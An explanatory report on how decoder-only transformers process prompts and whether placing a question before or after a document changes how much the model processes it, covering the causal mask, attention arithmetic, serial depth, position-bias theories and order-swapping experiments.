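# Does the position of a task in a prompt change how much a language model processes it?

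## How a transformer reads a prompt and writes an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, such as a lease followed by a question about how the lease ends, and the model writes an answer. The user could also put the question before the lease. This would make little difference to a person with both in front of them, but it changes the computation in most current models, because what they compute at each point in a text can depend only on the text up to and including that point. The order of a prompt therefore determines which of its parts can affect how the model processes the others. It is less clear whether the order also determines how much the model processes the task, partly because "how much" has several meanings.

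### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A small separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Every token belongs to a fixed vocabulary. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of open model designs, lists vocabularies of roughly 115,000 to 248,000 tokens for models released in autumn 2026.

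The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced this design, the transformer, for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They used vectors of 512 numbers and two stacks of six layers, one to read the source sentence and one to write the translation. Most current language models keep only a version of the writing stack, the decoder, so they are called decoder-only transformers. They also use longer vectors and many more layers. Raschka gives 52 layers for one 33-billion-parameter coding model and 78 for Tencent's Hy4.

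Inside a layer, two operations update each token's vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, using the same weights at every position. Each operation adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it. A 50-layer model therefore produces 5,000 hidden states for a text of 100 tokens. The symbol h_t stands for the hidden state of token t at the layer under discussion.

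The effect of prompt order depends on how attention works. Each layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of token i's query with the key of each token j, which scores how well the two match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer sums all the tokens' value vectors using those weights. In the sentence "The tenant may renew the lease if she signs it by May", the query for "it" might strongly match the key for "lease", and the vector for "it" would then take in much of the value vector for "lease". Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, with different learned weights; Vaswani and colleagues used eight.

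### The causal mask

Nothing so far prevents "lease" from drawing on "it" as well. The causal mask does. Before the softmax, the layer adds a table M to the scores:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k + M) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d_k is the length of a key vector. The entry of M for tokens i and j is zero when j stands at or before i, and minus infinity when j stands after i. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. Because every layer applies the same rule, stacking layers opens no way round it, and the hidden state at token t is a function of the text up to t and of nothing else:

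h_t = f(x_1, ..., x_t)

According to *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026), the constraint means that h_t does not change if one swaps token t+1 for any other word or appends a whole book after it.

The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the full text is already there during training. Without a mask, the vector at position t could take in information from token t+1, which is the token the model has to predict. With the mask, one pass over a training text produces a prediction at every position without revealing the later tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the mask makes training resemble writing, when the later tokens do not exist yet.

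The formula sets an upper limit on what a token can draw on, and many current models stay well below it. In Marin's 48-layer base model, as Raschka describes it, only every fourth layer attends to the full text, and the others attend to the last 2,048 tokens. In another recent model, built on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 60 of the 70 layers attend to only the last 128 tokens. Those 60 layers can't attend directly to a question 1,000 tokens back, but the other ten can.

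### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

"Left to right" describes which results depend on which, not when the model computes them as it reads a prompt. No position depends on a later one, and each layer depends only on the output of the layer below, so the hardware can compute one layer for all prompt tokens together and then move up to the next. Engineers call this phase prefill, and Liu, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Decode-Branch Transformers*, describe it as a batch of large matrix operations over the whole prompt. The model therefore processes the document and the question at the same time, whichever comes first.

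During prefill, the model stores the keys and values of every token at every layer in the key-value cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the cache's size at about 320 KiB per token for a model of the Llama-3.1-70B type, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

To begin the answer, the model uses the top hidden state of the prompt's last token to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the system picks one token according to those probabilities. That token becomes the next input. It gets its own starting vector and passes through all the layers. At each layer, the model compares the token's query with the stored keys of all earlier tokens and adds the token's own key and value to the cache. The model then uses the token's top hidden state to produce the next token, and the process repeats until the answer ends.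 This second phase, decoding, cannot run in parallel as prefill does, because each token has to exist before the model can compute with it.

The stored states don't change while the model writes its answer. Because of the mask, h_t depends only on x_1 to x_t, and those tokens stay the same, so computing h_t again later would produce the same numbers. Operators of these systems rely on this. As Li and colleagues explain, two requests that begin with identical text can share the stored keys and values for that text, and the system then computes only what follows from the point where they diverge. If later text could alter earlier states, this sharing would corrupt the answers.

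Later tokens can attend selectively to earlier ones. A question that follows a document cannot change the document's hidden states, but the queries at the question's tokens can give heavy weight to one clause and almost none to the rest, and the question's hidden states can combine the retrieved information. If the question comes before the document, its tokens cannot attend to the document, but the document's tokens can attend to the question.

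A second restriction, which tends to get less attention, is vertical. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored state stays at the depth where the model produced it. Only higher layers can read it. If the model works something out about the lease near the top of the stack, the lower layers can't use that result when they process the next token. Only the chosen token itself passes from the top back to the bottom, and a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries less than 18 bits, compared with the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

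Some recent designs change parts of this process. Wang and colleagues feed the top hidden state back in together with the chosen token. Looped models run some of their layers more than once. Raschka lists GLM-5.4 as having 78 distinct layers but 106 layer applications per token. Other models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep a running summary of the text and overwrite it as they go. In all of these designs, the hidden state at token t still depends only on tokens 1 to t. Text diffusion models differ more from the standard design. DiffusionGemma, the subject of *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), revises a block of tokens together over up to 48 steps, usually 12 to 16, instead of writing them one after another.

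### Position, primacy and recency

Attention compares contents, and by itself it has no notion of order. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows this with one line of algebra: without a mask or any added signal, shuffling the input tokens merely shuffles the outputs in the same way, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give each word the same vector. Models therefore need some mark of position. The default today, according to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), is rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to the token's place in the text. When the layer takes the dot product of the two, the absolute places cancel and only the distance between the tokens remains. Each key's rotation depends on its own place alone, so a stored key normally stays valid as the text grows. (Certain methods for stretching a model to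 longer texts change the angles along the way, and the system then has to rotate the old keys afresh. The content behind them stays the same.)

Some layers, including the full-reach layers in the Marin model, have no position signal. The mask still provides information about order, because the first token can draw on one token and the tenth on ten. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) cites several studies in which causal transformers determined order from the mask alone.

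The terms in RoPE oscillate with distance, and nothing guarantees that a score shrinks as two tokens move apart, so Li warns against concluding from a distance-based code that nearby text must count for more. Researchers have to measure which parts of a prompt have the most influence. They speak of primacy when text early in the prompt has more influence than text in the middle, and of recency when text late in the prompt does. A model can show both at once, in which case information in the middle has the least influence. Both terms describe influence on the output, not how much computing went into the early or late tokens.

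### Reasoning tokens

Many current models write out their working before they answer. The tokens in this working, called reasoning tokens or chain of thought, serve a different purpose from those in the answer, but the model produces them the same way, one at a time, and reads them back like any other text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company hides these tokens from users of its programming interface, but they still take up room in the model's context and users are charged for them.

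Reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt, so each of them can draw on both the document and the question, whichever comes first. They also offer a way around the vertical restriction. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a standard transformer, written reasoning is the only way for results from later layers to get back to earlier ones. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, all the layers can process it, starting from the first.

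### Five meanings of "processed"

Someone who asks whether a model processes a task more when it stands first, or last, could be asking about any of five quantities.

The simplest measure of how much a model processes a task is the number of additions and multiplications it performs at the task's tokens. Every token goes through every layer, so most of this arithmetic is the same wherever the task appears in the prompt. The arithmetic for attention grows with the number of earlier tokens that each token can attend to.

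Another is the number of positions whose hidden states can depend on the task. Under the causal mask, these are the positions after the task, plus some or all of the task's own. A position counts even if it has access to the task but doesn't use it.

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes a chain of 999 additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, takes a chain of only 10. Transformers do an enormous amount of work in parallel like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that one pass through Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, has a depth of at most 11,662 steps at its maximum text length, and only 340 of those steps come from the length of the text. Across open models, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization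 of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth mostly tracks the number of layers. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work but very little depth, whereas each new token the model writes adds another pass through the layers to the chain.

Another measure is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes about the task. This is the closest measure to what people mean by "thinking about" something, but counting these tokens takes some judgement because a single sentence of reasoning may restate the document, plan the answer and move to an unrelated topic.

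The last of the five is the task's effect on the output, meaning how much the answer changes, or how much more often it is right, when someone rewords, moves or removes the task. It is the one users care about, and the only one they can observe without knowing the architecture or seeing the reasoning.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. Moving a task to the front of a long prompt lets more positions attend to it, but slightly reduces the arithmetic on the task's own tokens, because they have less text before them to attend to. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports that padding prompts with rows of full stops did not improve accuracy, although it adds both arithmetic and positions that can attend to the task. The models that Wang and colleagues trained with hidden-state feedback did better at generating mathematics and code,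 often with shorter reasoning. A finding about one of these five quantities is therefore weak evidence about the others until someone shows a link between them.

A prompt might contain a 1,000-token document and a 20-token question about it. In the task-first order, the question fills positions 1 to 20 and the document positions 21 to 1,020. In the task-last order, the document fills positions 1 to 1,000 and the question positions 1,001 to 1,020. Both prompts have the same words and length, and the answer starts from position 1,020 in both. The hidden states of the part that comes first don't depend on the part that follows, so the question can't affect the document's hidden states in the task-last order, and the document can't affect the question's in the task-first order. The question is at an edge of the prompt in both orders, so primacy would favour it in the task-first order and recency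 in the task-last order. Does the model process those 20 tokens more in one order than in the other, or only differently, and in which of the five senses of processing?

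## What the architecture implies by itself

Some of the answer follows from the model's design, regardless of its training. The causal mask determines which positions can draw on which parts of the prompt, and the number and size of the layers determine how much arithmetic each token takes. These facts show what a model could do with each ordering of the prompt, but not what it does.

### Counting positions

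In the task-first order, all 1,000 document positions come after the question, so the model can use the question when computing every one of their hidden states. For example, it could mark a clause about notice periods as relevant to how the lease ends and a clause about parking as irrelevant. In the task-last order, the document positions come before the question, so the model has to encode the lease in a form that would work for whatever question might follow. It can use both the lease and the question only at the 20 question positions and the answer positions.

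The count becomes more lopsided if it includes only positions that can draw on the complete question. Because a token can't draw on later tokens, only position 1,020 qualifies in the task-last order, compared with 1,001 positions (20 to 1,020) in the task-first order.

The task-last order, however, gives the question better access to the document. Suppose the question is "When does it end?" In the task-first order, the model can't work out at the word "it" that the user means a lease, because nothing earlier mentions one, so it has to do this at later positions. In the task-last order, all 20 question positions can draw on all 1,000 document tokens, while the document positions in the task-first order can draw on only half of them on average.

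In both orders, only the last prompt position can draw on every token. It holds a document token in the task-first order and a question token in the task-last order. Chat systems usually append a few marker tokens to the user's text, and their positions can also draw on all of that text.

Putting the question first lets more positions use it, but in Ok and Lee's multiple-choice experiments, models did better when the question came after the context. The number of positions that can use the task therefore doesn't determine answer quality by itself. One reason is that a position that can use the task may not do so. Training pushes the hidden state at each document position to help predict the document's next word, and an earlier question about the lease may be of little help in predicting the lease's next word.

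### What the earlier states cannot contain

Ok and Lee turn the limit on the question's states into a short proof. Their prompts put a question and its answer options before a passage, but the argument carries over directly to the lease. Let Q be the question, D the document and h_Q the hidden states at the question's tokens. In the task-first order the mask gives h_Q = f(Q). Anyone who has Q and the model's weights can compute h_Q exactly, so there is no uncertainty about h_Q left for the document to reduce:

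I(h_Q ; D | Q) = 0

The expression on the left is conditional mutual information. It measures how much D would reveal about h_Q to someone who already has Q.

The condition "given Q" is needed because the question can itself carry information about the document. A question about how a lease ends makes it likely that a lease follows, and the question's states can reflect that expectation. But they contain nothing about the particular lease beyond what could be inferred from the question's wording. Likewise, when the task comes last, the document's states contain nothing about the question beyond what could be inferred from the document. The proof uses only the left-to-right rule, so it also covers recurrent models. The limit does not apply to a second copy of the question placed after the document, because that copy's states depend on the document as well as both copies of the question.

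The result constrains the hidden states but not the final answer. The state at the last position depends on both Q and D in either order, and Ok and Lee point out that a perfect matcher at that position could make up for everything the earlier states lack. They still call the last position a bottleneck because, in their account, the model has to compare the passage with the options there in a single pass, using option states computed without the passage.

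This claim is stronger than what the proof establishes. When the options come before the passage, the passage's tokens can attend to them, so a model could do much of the comparison at those tokens, spread over hundreds of positions. The equation allows this, but only experiments can show whether models do it. When the passage comes first, the question's states may contain information about it, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that they will.

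### How much arithmetic each token takes

Each weight in a model takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N operations at each token, wherever the token stands. (In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token, N counts only those.)

Attention adds a part that does depend on position. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights coding model, derives its size from two matrix products: queries with keys, and attention weights with values. In a layer of width d, the query of the token at position t meets t keys, which takes about 2dt operations. Summing t values with their weights takes another 2dt. Over L layers this gives

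operations at position t ≈ 2N + 4Ldt

*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) gives the same expression for models without a causal mask, in which every token attends to the full text. With the mask, the attention term averaged over a text is half as large, because the average token has half the text before it.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives these figures:

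| Position | Operations from the weights | Operations from attention over earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 billion | 0.01 billion |
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.5 billion |
| 30,500 | 16 billion | 16 billion |
| 100,000 | 16 billion | 52 billion |

In the running example, this model performs about 320 billion operations at the 20 question tokens when they come first and about 331 billion when they come last. By this measure, the task gets roughly 3% more processing when it comes last. The total for the whole prompt is the same in both orders, because the model scores each of the 20 × 1,000 pairs of a question token and a document token once per attention operation either way. The order only affects which token in the pair supplies the query and which supplies the key and value.

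The extra arithmetic at late positions comes from scoring more keys and averaging more values. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) classes the two attention products as token mixing that uses no parameters. The average is still 4,096 numbers per layer, and the same weights then transform it. A token at position 100,000 gets no additional layers or weights and no second pass over what it has retrieved, so the 52 billion operations let the model search a much longer lease but don't add processing of the clause it finds.

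Attention's look-up over earlier tokens matters because matching a question to the right clause is part of answering it. But the number of operations in the look-up doesn't reliably indicate how well the model makes that match. Attention weights must sum to one, so in a longer text the same total is divided among more tokens. Some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and their look-up stops growing once the text fills the window. For models built mostly from such layers, a formula that counts every earlier token overstates the look-up's computation by a wide margin.

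### Width and depth

The tokens between a task and its answer let the model do more computation in parallel, but they add almost nothing to the number of steps it can do in sequence. Attention can carry information from an earlier token to a later one, but each such move also goes up a layer, because a token's update in layer 5 uses the other tokens' states after layer 4. In a 32-layer model, a chain of dependent steps can therefore make at most 32 moves between tokens, whether the prompt has 50 tokens or 50,000. If the question comes before a 1,000-token document, the model can compute something about the question at each of those tokens in parallel, but it can't pass a running result through them one by one, because that would take far more than 32 moves.

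Length still contributes a little, through the sums that attention takes over the text. For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the maximum depth at 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the prompt adds only 20 steps. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation for any standard transformer with full attention:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here S is the length of the text and the brackets mean rounding up. The 32-layer model from the table has a depth of about 2,400 steps at 1,020 tokens and about 2,620 at 100,000, so the depth grows by 9% when the text becomes almost 100 times as long. The two papers define a step differently, so their totals are not comparable. Neither formula depends on the order of the prompt. In both orders, the model can first combine information from the question and the document in the lowest layer, which leaves the same number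 of layers for working with the result.

Each token the model writes and reads back lengthens the chain of steps by another pass through all the layers. An answer that begins after 100 reasoning tokens can depend on 101 consecutive passes, or roughly 240,000 steps in the same model.

Tokens add depth only when the model generates them itself. If a user pastes a worked solution of 100 tokens into the prompt, the model reads all of it in parallel and gains no depth. If the model writes the same 100 tokens, it has to finish each one before starting the next. The pasted solution may still help a great deal, because it contains results that are already worked out. Filler tokens contain no such results, so any benefit has to come from width, and there are theorems about how much width alone can achieve.

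Some problems seem to need depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw on complexity theory to argue that, under widely believed conjectures, an ordinary computer can solve some problems in a reasonable number of steps that circuits cannot solve if their depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. Their example is planning in a Markov decision process, which means choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. If a problem is too deep for one pass, moving the question around in the prompt will not help, but written reasoning might. These results are about inputs that grow without limit, though, and the depth limit may never matter for many everyday prompts. Finding the right clause in a lease, for example, probably takes only a few dependent steps.

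The argument depends on how the layers are built, and it weakens for some recent designs. A recurrent layer passes its running summary from each token to the next without going up a layer. In a model made of such layers, depth grows with L + T, so 1,000 tokens between the task and the answer can add a chain of about 1,000 steps. Sheffield and colleagues find markedly more depth per layer in Kimi-K3, which uses recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. Text diffusion models can gain depth by revising their drafts. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, one revision step has a depth of at most 23,571, close to the 21,235 of a comparable Gemma 4 model. A full run of 48 steps is about 48 times as deep if the count continues through the intermediate drafts.

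Looped models multiply the depth of each pass by the number of loops. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra works this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the number of loops is fixed, every token gets the same depth regardless of its position. A design that chose the number of loops separately for each token could in principle apply more loops to the task than to the rest of the prompt.

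### Why the edges of a prompt may weigh more

None of these counts measures the task's weight at the last position, where the model begins its answer. Researchers have also tried to derive that weight from the architecture. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the transformer to its attention layers and calculates what share of each token's content comes from each input token. The attention weights of each layer form a table in which row i holds the shares that token i takes from tokens 1 to i. Multiplying the tables of all the layers gives the cumulative shares, which include content that reaches a token through other tokens.

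Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens. After one layer, the third token draws equally on all three. After two layers, 61% of its content comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers, the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token's share grows because that token can attend only to itself, while each later token also mixes in content from the tokens before it.

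Wu and colleagues prove that the drift toward the first token occurs even when attention is unequal. If the model's weights are bounded, softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least ε, and after t layers the share of token j is at most C(1 − (j−1)ε)^t, for some constant C below one. With more layers, the first token's share approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. Restricting attention to a sliding window slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

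Position encodings can pull the other way. In one family of models, the attention score falls by a fixed amount m for each token of distance. The cumulative share of a token at distance x is then, up to constant factors,

(t+x choose x) × e^(−mx)

The first factor, the number of routes through the layers from one token to the other, grows with depth. The second shrinks with distance. Their product peaks x = t/(e^m − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the decay. In a 32-layer model, the peak is about 300 tokens before the current one when m = 0.1, and 26 tokens before it when m = 0.8, the value used in the paper's experiments. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger decay moves it towards the end. For RoPE, the paper derives the same kind of trade-off with a much weaker decay, but only by assuming that the model relies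 on the slowly rotating parts of its queries and keys.

The paper tests small attention-only networks that retrieve a label from eight labelled items. When the training data had no positional bias, deeper networks favoured early items more strongly, and both kinds of position encoding reduced the bias toward early items. Accuracy dipped for items in the middle only when the relevant item in the training data had always been first or last.

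The attention-only theory, however, greatly overstates the effect of position in large models. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a formula for the equal-attention case. By this formula, the first 20 of the 1,020 tokens in the running example account for 2% of the last token's content after one layer, 45% after four and 95% after eight. In a 32-layer model, a question placed before the document would overwhelm it, and a question placed after it would have practically no influence. Pretrained models don't behave this way, and Wu and colleagues themselves left the discrepancy as an open problem.

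Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, resolve it by putting back a part that the earlier theory left out, the residual connection. Each layer adds its attention result to the vector it received, so much of a token's content simply stays where it is. Their table for one layer is

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where I is the table in which every token keeps all of its own content, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of attention in that layer. Three forces then compete. The causal mask still moves influence towards early tokens. A small λ keeps it at recent ones, and so does any position encoding that favours nearby tokens.

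How much each position contributes depends heavily on λ. With 32 layers, equal attention and an illustrative λ of 0.1, content goes through attention about three times instead of 32. Chowdhury's formula also covers this case. By that formula, the first 20 tokens of the running example supply about 32% of the last token's content, 20 tokens from the middle supply 0.7%, and the last 20 supply 3.7%, which makes a lopsided U. Nearly all of the 3.7% comes from the last token itself, so without help from position encodings, the other 19 tokens of a task-last question would gain little from being near the end. With λ at 0.5, content goes through attention about 16 times, and almost all of it comes from the first 20 tokens again.

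Adding residual connections therefore does not by itself prevent the collapse. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that in an infinitely deep network the outcome depends on the sum of λ over all the layers. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite, but if it is infinite, as it is for any fixed λ above zero, the first token ends up with all the influence. Real models have a few dozen layers, so the outcome for them depends on how far the drift has gone by the last layer.

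The same researchers estimated λ for each layer of ten pretrained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, from the size of the attention result relative to the vector it is added to. They then compared the predicted profile of influence with a measured one, which records how strongly a small change in each token's input vector affects the probability of the model's next token. The distance between two profiles is 0 if they are identical and 1 if one puts all the influence at the start of the text and the other puts it all at the end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.09 for their theory, 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.60 for a version with λ fixed at one half. The agreement is close, but the main comparison used texts of only 256 tokens. For the RoPE models, the researchers also took the attention patterns from the trained networks, averaged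 over many texts, so those predictions depend partly on what the models had learned.

Chowdhury similarly objects that a theory with λ measured in trained models cannot separate architecture from training. In a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, Chowdhury found that the influence profile was already U-shaped and that removing RoPE left it virtually unchanged. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that their estimate of λ uses no influence measurements, and that Chowdhury's model, with equal attention and one constant λ, is a special case of theirs. The two results are more compatible than the exchange suggests, because random weights are enough to produce the U, while predicting its steepness in a given trained model requires values measured in that model.

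Training also adds detail that neither theory predicts. After pretraining, Chowdhury's Qwen2 model kept the overall U shape but also had sharp spikes of influence. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes appeared at the joins. A question that follows a long document begins a new segment, so its opening words might have extra influence for that reason as well as for being near the end.

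For the lease, the theories predict a disadvantage in the middle of the document and some advantage for a question at either edge. Which edge is better depends on the model's depth, its λ values and its position encoding, so the answer differs between models. The profiles are also averages over many texts, with most of the effect of content removed. In a particular prompt, a question can draw strong attention because its keys match the current queries, even in a position that gets little attention on average. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how closely this kind of influence tracks success at a task.

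## Experiments that swap the question and the material

Theory doesn't settle whether a question works better at the start or the end of a prompt. A direct test is to give a model the same question and document in both orders and count the correct answers. This measures the task's effect on the output, the last of the five quantities, but doesn't show how much arithmetic or reasoning the model did on the question.

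For a long time, researchers put either the question or the passage first without checking whether the order mattered. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, found both orders in published work, sometimes within the same paper, and compared them on nine models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. In the main experiment, four of these models answered questions from three collections, each question with a short passage containing the answer. The models got 49.9% right with the passage first and 36.4% with the question first. The difference was largest for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which got 64.5% right on real Google search queries with the passage first and 33.3% with the question first.

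Part of that gap may come from the wording of the prompts. In the format the paper gives, a task-first prompt ended with the passage and had no cue such as "Answer:". A model trained only to continue text might well have continued the passage. A task-last prompt ended with the question, and the natural continuation of a question is an answer. One of the paper's other results fits this suspicion. When Shaier and colleagues put a pair of "emphasize" tags around the passage, GPT-J's task-first score rose from 33.3% to 69.0%, above its untagged task-last score. The tags added no information about the question, but the closing tag did mark where the passage stopped. (Asterisks in the same places lowered the score to 26.9%, so models of this generation were sensitive to almost anything.)

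### Twenty-one models in both orders

Ok and Lee ran a larger comparison that avoids this problem. They tested 21 decoder-only models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each item had a passage, a question and four answer options. The task-last prompt gave them in that order, and the task-first prompt put the question and options before the passage. Both prompts ended with the same line asking which of A to D was the answer. Ok and Lee took the letter with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model answered in a single pass without writing any reasoning.

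| Test | Task-last | Task-first |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil-service exam) | 39.1% | 32.9% |
| SciQ (school science) | 94.2% | 86.9% |
| RACE-M (English exams, middle school) | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| RACE-H (English exams, high school) | 69.5% | 48.8% |
| Average | 69.3% | 54.5% |

All 21 models did better on average with the task last. The smallest gap was 10.0 points, for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the largest was 18.6, for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Larger models were no less sensitive to the order. In the Qwen 2.5 base models, the gap grew from 10.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 16.4 at 7 billion, perhaps because the smallest model made less use of the passage to begin with.

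Ok and Lee attribute the larger gaps on the two RACE tests to their longer passages. The evidence for this is thin. RACE-H has longer passages than RACE-M but a smaller gap. SciQ has short passages, but a strong model hardly needs them. Gemini 3 Flash, which Ok and Lee also tested, answered 92.7% of the SciQ questions correctly without seeing any passage. On LogiQA, many of the models scored not far above the 25% they would get by guessing. The order therefore had little room to affect scores on SciQ or LogiQA, whatever the length of the passages.

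The gap was also larger when the correct answer was A (22.4 points) than when it was D (9.9 points). Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage in the task-first order. The mask hides the passage from all four options, so it can't explain this difference by itself. Distance from the passage might explain it, as might a tendency to choose D when unsure.

### Habit and forgetting

The gap could arise because exam papers usually print the passage before the questions, so a model may have seen few examples of the opposite order in training. Ok and Lee tested this explanation in two ways. First, they compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions. They reasoned that instruction data, which teaches a model to follow requests, mostly puts the passage first, so the tuned models should have a larger gap if the explanation were right. Across nine matched pairs, the average gap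 was 14.7 points for the base models and 14.1 for the tuned ones. Second, they put up to five worked examples in the task-first format at the start of the prompt. Five examples raised the average task-first score from 54.5% to 57.6%, still far below the 69.3% that the models reached with the passage first and no examples.

These results make instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out habits from pretraining. A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so comparing them can't show what both learned there. Five examples can show a model the format, but they don't change its weights. A model may have learned from millions of documents to check each option against the passage as it processes the option. That method fails when the passage comes after the options, and five examples are unlikely to teach the model a new one. A few models gained a lot from the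 examples, including the smallest Qwen 3 model (11 points) and the Gemma base model with 2 billion parameters (9 points), which suggests that unfamiliarity with the format accounts for at least some of their gap.

Shaier and colleagues had looked at familiarity more directly, through perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the task-first order were simply unfamiliar to the models, its prompts should have higher perplexity. They did on average, but only slightly (19.8 against 19.1), and the differences didn't correspond to differences in accuracy. On the search queries, Llama 2 had higher perplexity with the passage-first prompts but still answered more questions correctly with them. However, a model could predict a task-first prompt well without having learned to use it.

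Ok and Lee did not train any models, so the role of pretraining is still an open question. A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same texts, but with every question moved in front of its passage for one of the models.

Forgetting is easier to rule out. The task-first order puts the options in the middle of the prompt, where models tend to use information least, so Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat each option word for word after the full prompt. The models reproduced 94.7% of the options exactly in the task-first order and 93.5% in the task-last order. They chose badly between the options even though the wording was clearly still available to them.

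### Models without the causal mask

That leaves the causal mask. As the proof in the previous section shows, the options' hidden states contain nothing about a passage that comes later. If this is what costs accuracy, the gap should disappear in models whose options can draw on the whole prompt. Ok and Lee ran the same tests on several other architectures:

| Model | Task-last | Task-first | No passage |
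|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (encoder-only) | 22.3% | 21.7% | – |
| Flan-T5-Base (encoder-decoder) | 67.4% | 65.0% | – |
| Flan-T5-XL (encoder-decoder) | 77.4% | 76.0% | – |
| Dream 7B, base (text diffusion) | 77.6% | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Dream 7B, instruct (text diffusion) | 79.6% | 78.1% | 61.5% |
| FalconMamba 7B, base (state-space) | 72.2% | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (hybrid, LogiQA only) | 66.8% | 46.7% | 47.0% |

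Encoder-only models such as BERT read the whole text in both directions, and the six that Ok and Lee tested had an average gap of almost exactly zero. These models scored between 21% and 24% on questions with four options, which is about what guessing would give. A model that is guessing gets the same score in any order, so the near-zero gap is not evidence for or against the mask explanation, although Ok and Lee count it in favour.

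Flan-T5 and Dream are better evidence because they can do the task. Flan-T5 processes the prompt with an encoder that has no causal mask, then generates the answer with a decoder. The gap averaged 2.3 points across its four sizes, and the second smallest, Flan-T5-Base, was about as accurate in the task-last order as the average decoder-only model. Dream, which revises masked text and lets tokens within a block attend to each other in both directions, did equally well in both orders. It scored about 16 points lower without the passage, so it was using the passage in either position.

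FalconMamba helps to identify which part of the design matters. It is a state-space model, a recurrent design without attention. Its gap was 18.2 points, larger than the average for the 21 transformers. Qwen3-Next, which combines recurrent layers with ordinary attention, had a gap of 20.1 points on LogiQA. The common factor in the models with large gaps is therefore that they read left to right, whether or not they use attention. (Ok and Lee also tested five smaller state-space models, but these were guessing too.)

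Flan-T5 and Dream differ from the other models in both their masks and their training. Their results show that a model without a left-to-right mask can handle both orders, but not whether left-to-right models have trouble with the task-first order because of the mask or because of their training.

### Blocking and restoring the route from passage to options

Intervening inside a model avoids the problem of comparing different models. In the task-last order, the options can attend to the passage. Ok and Lee blocked this by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.

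The drop is weaker support than it looks, because the blocked score is 12 points below what the same models achieved in the task-first order, where the options can't attend to the passage either. Some information can also still reach the options despite the block, since they attend to the question, which attends to the passage. If missing information were the whole explanation, the blocked models should have done at least as well as in the task-first order.

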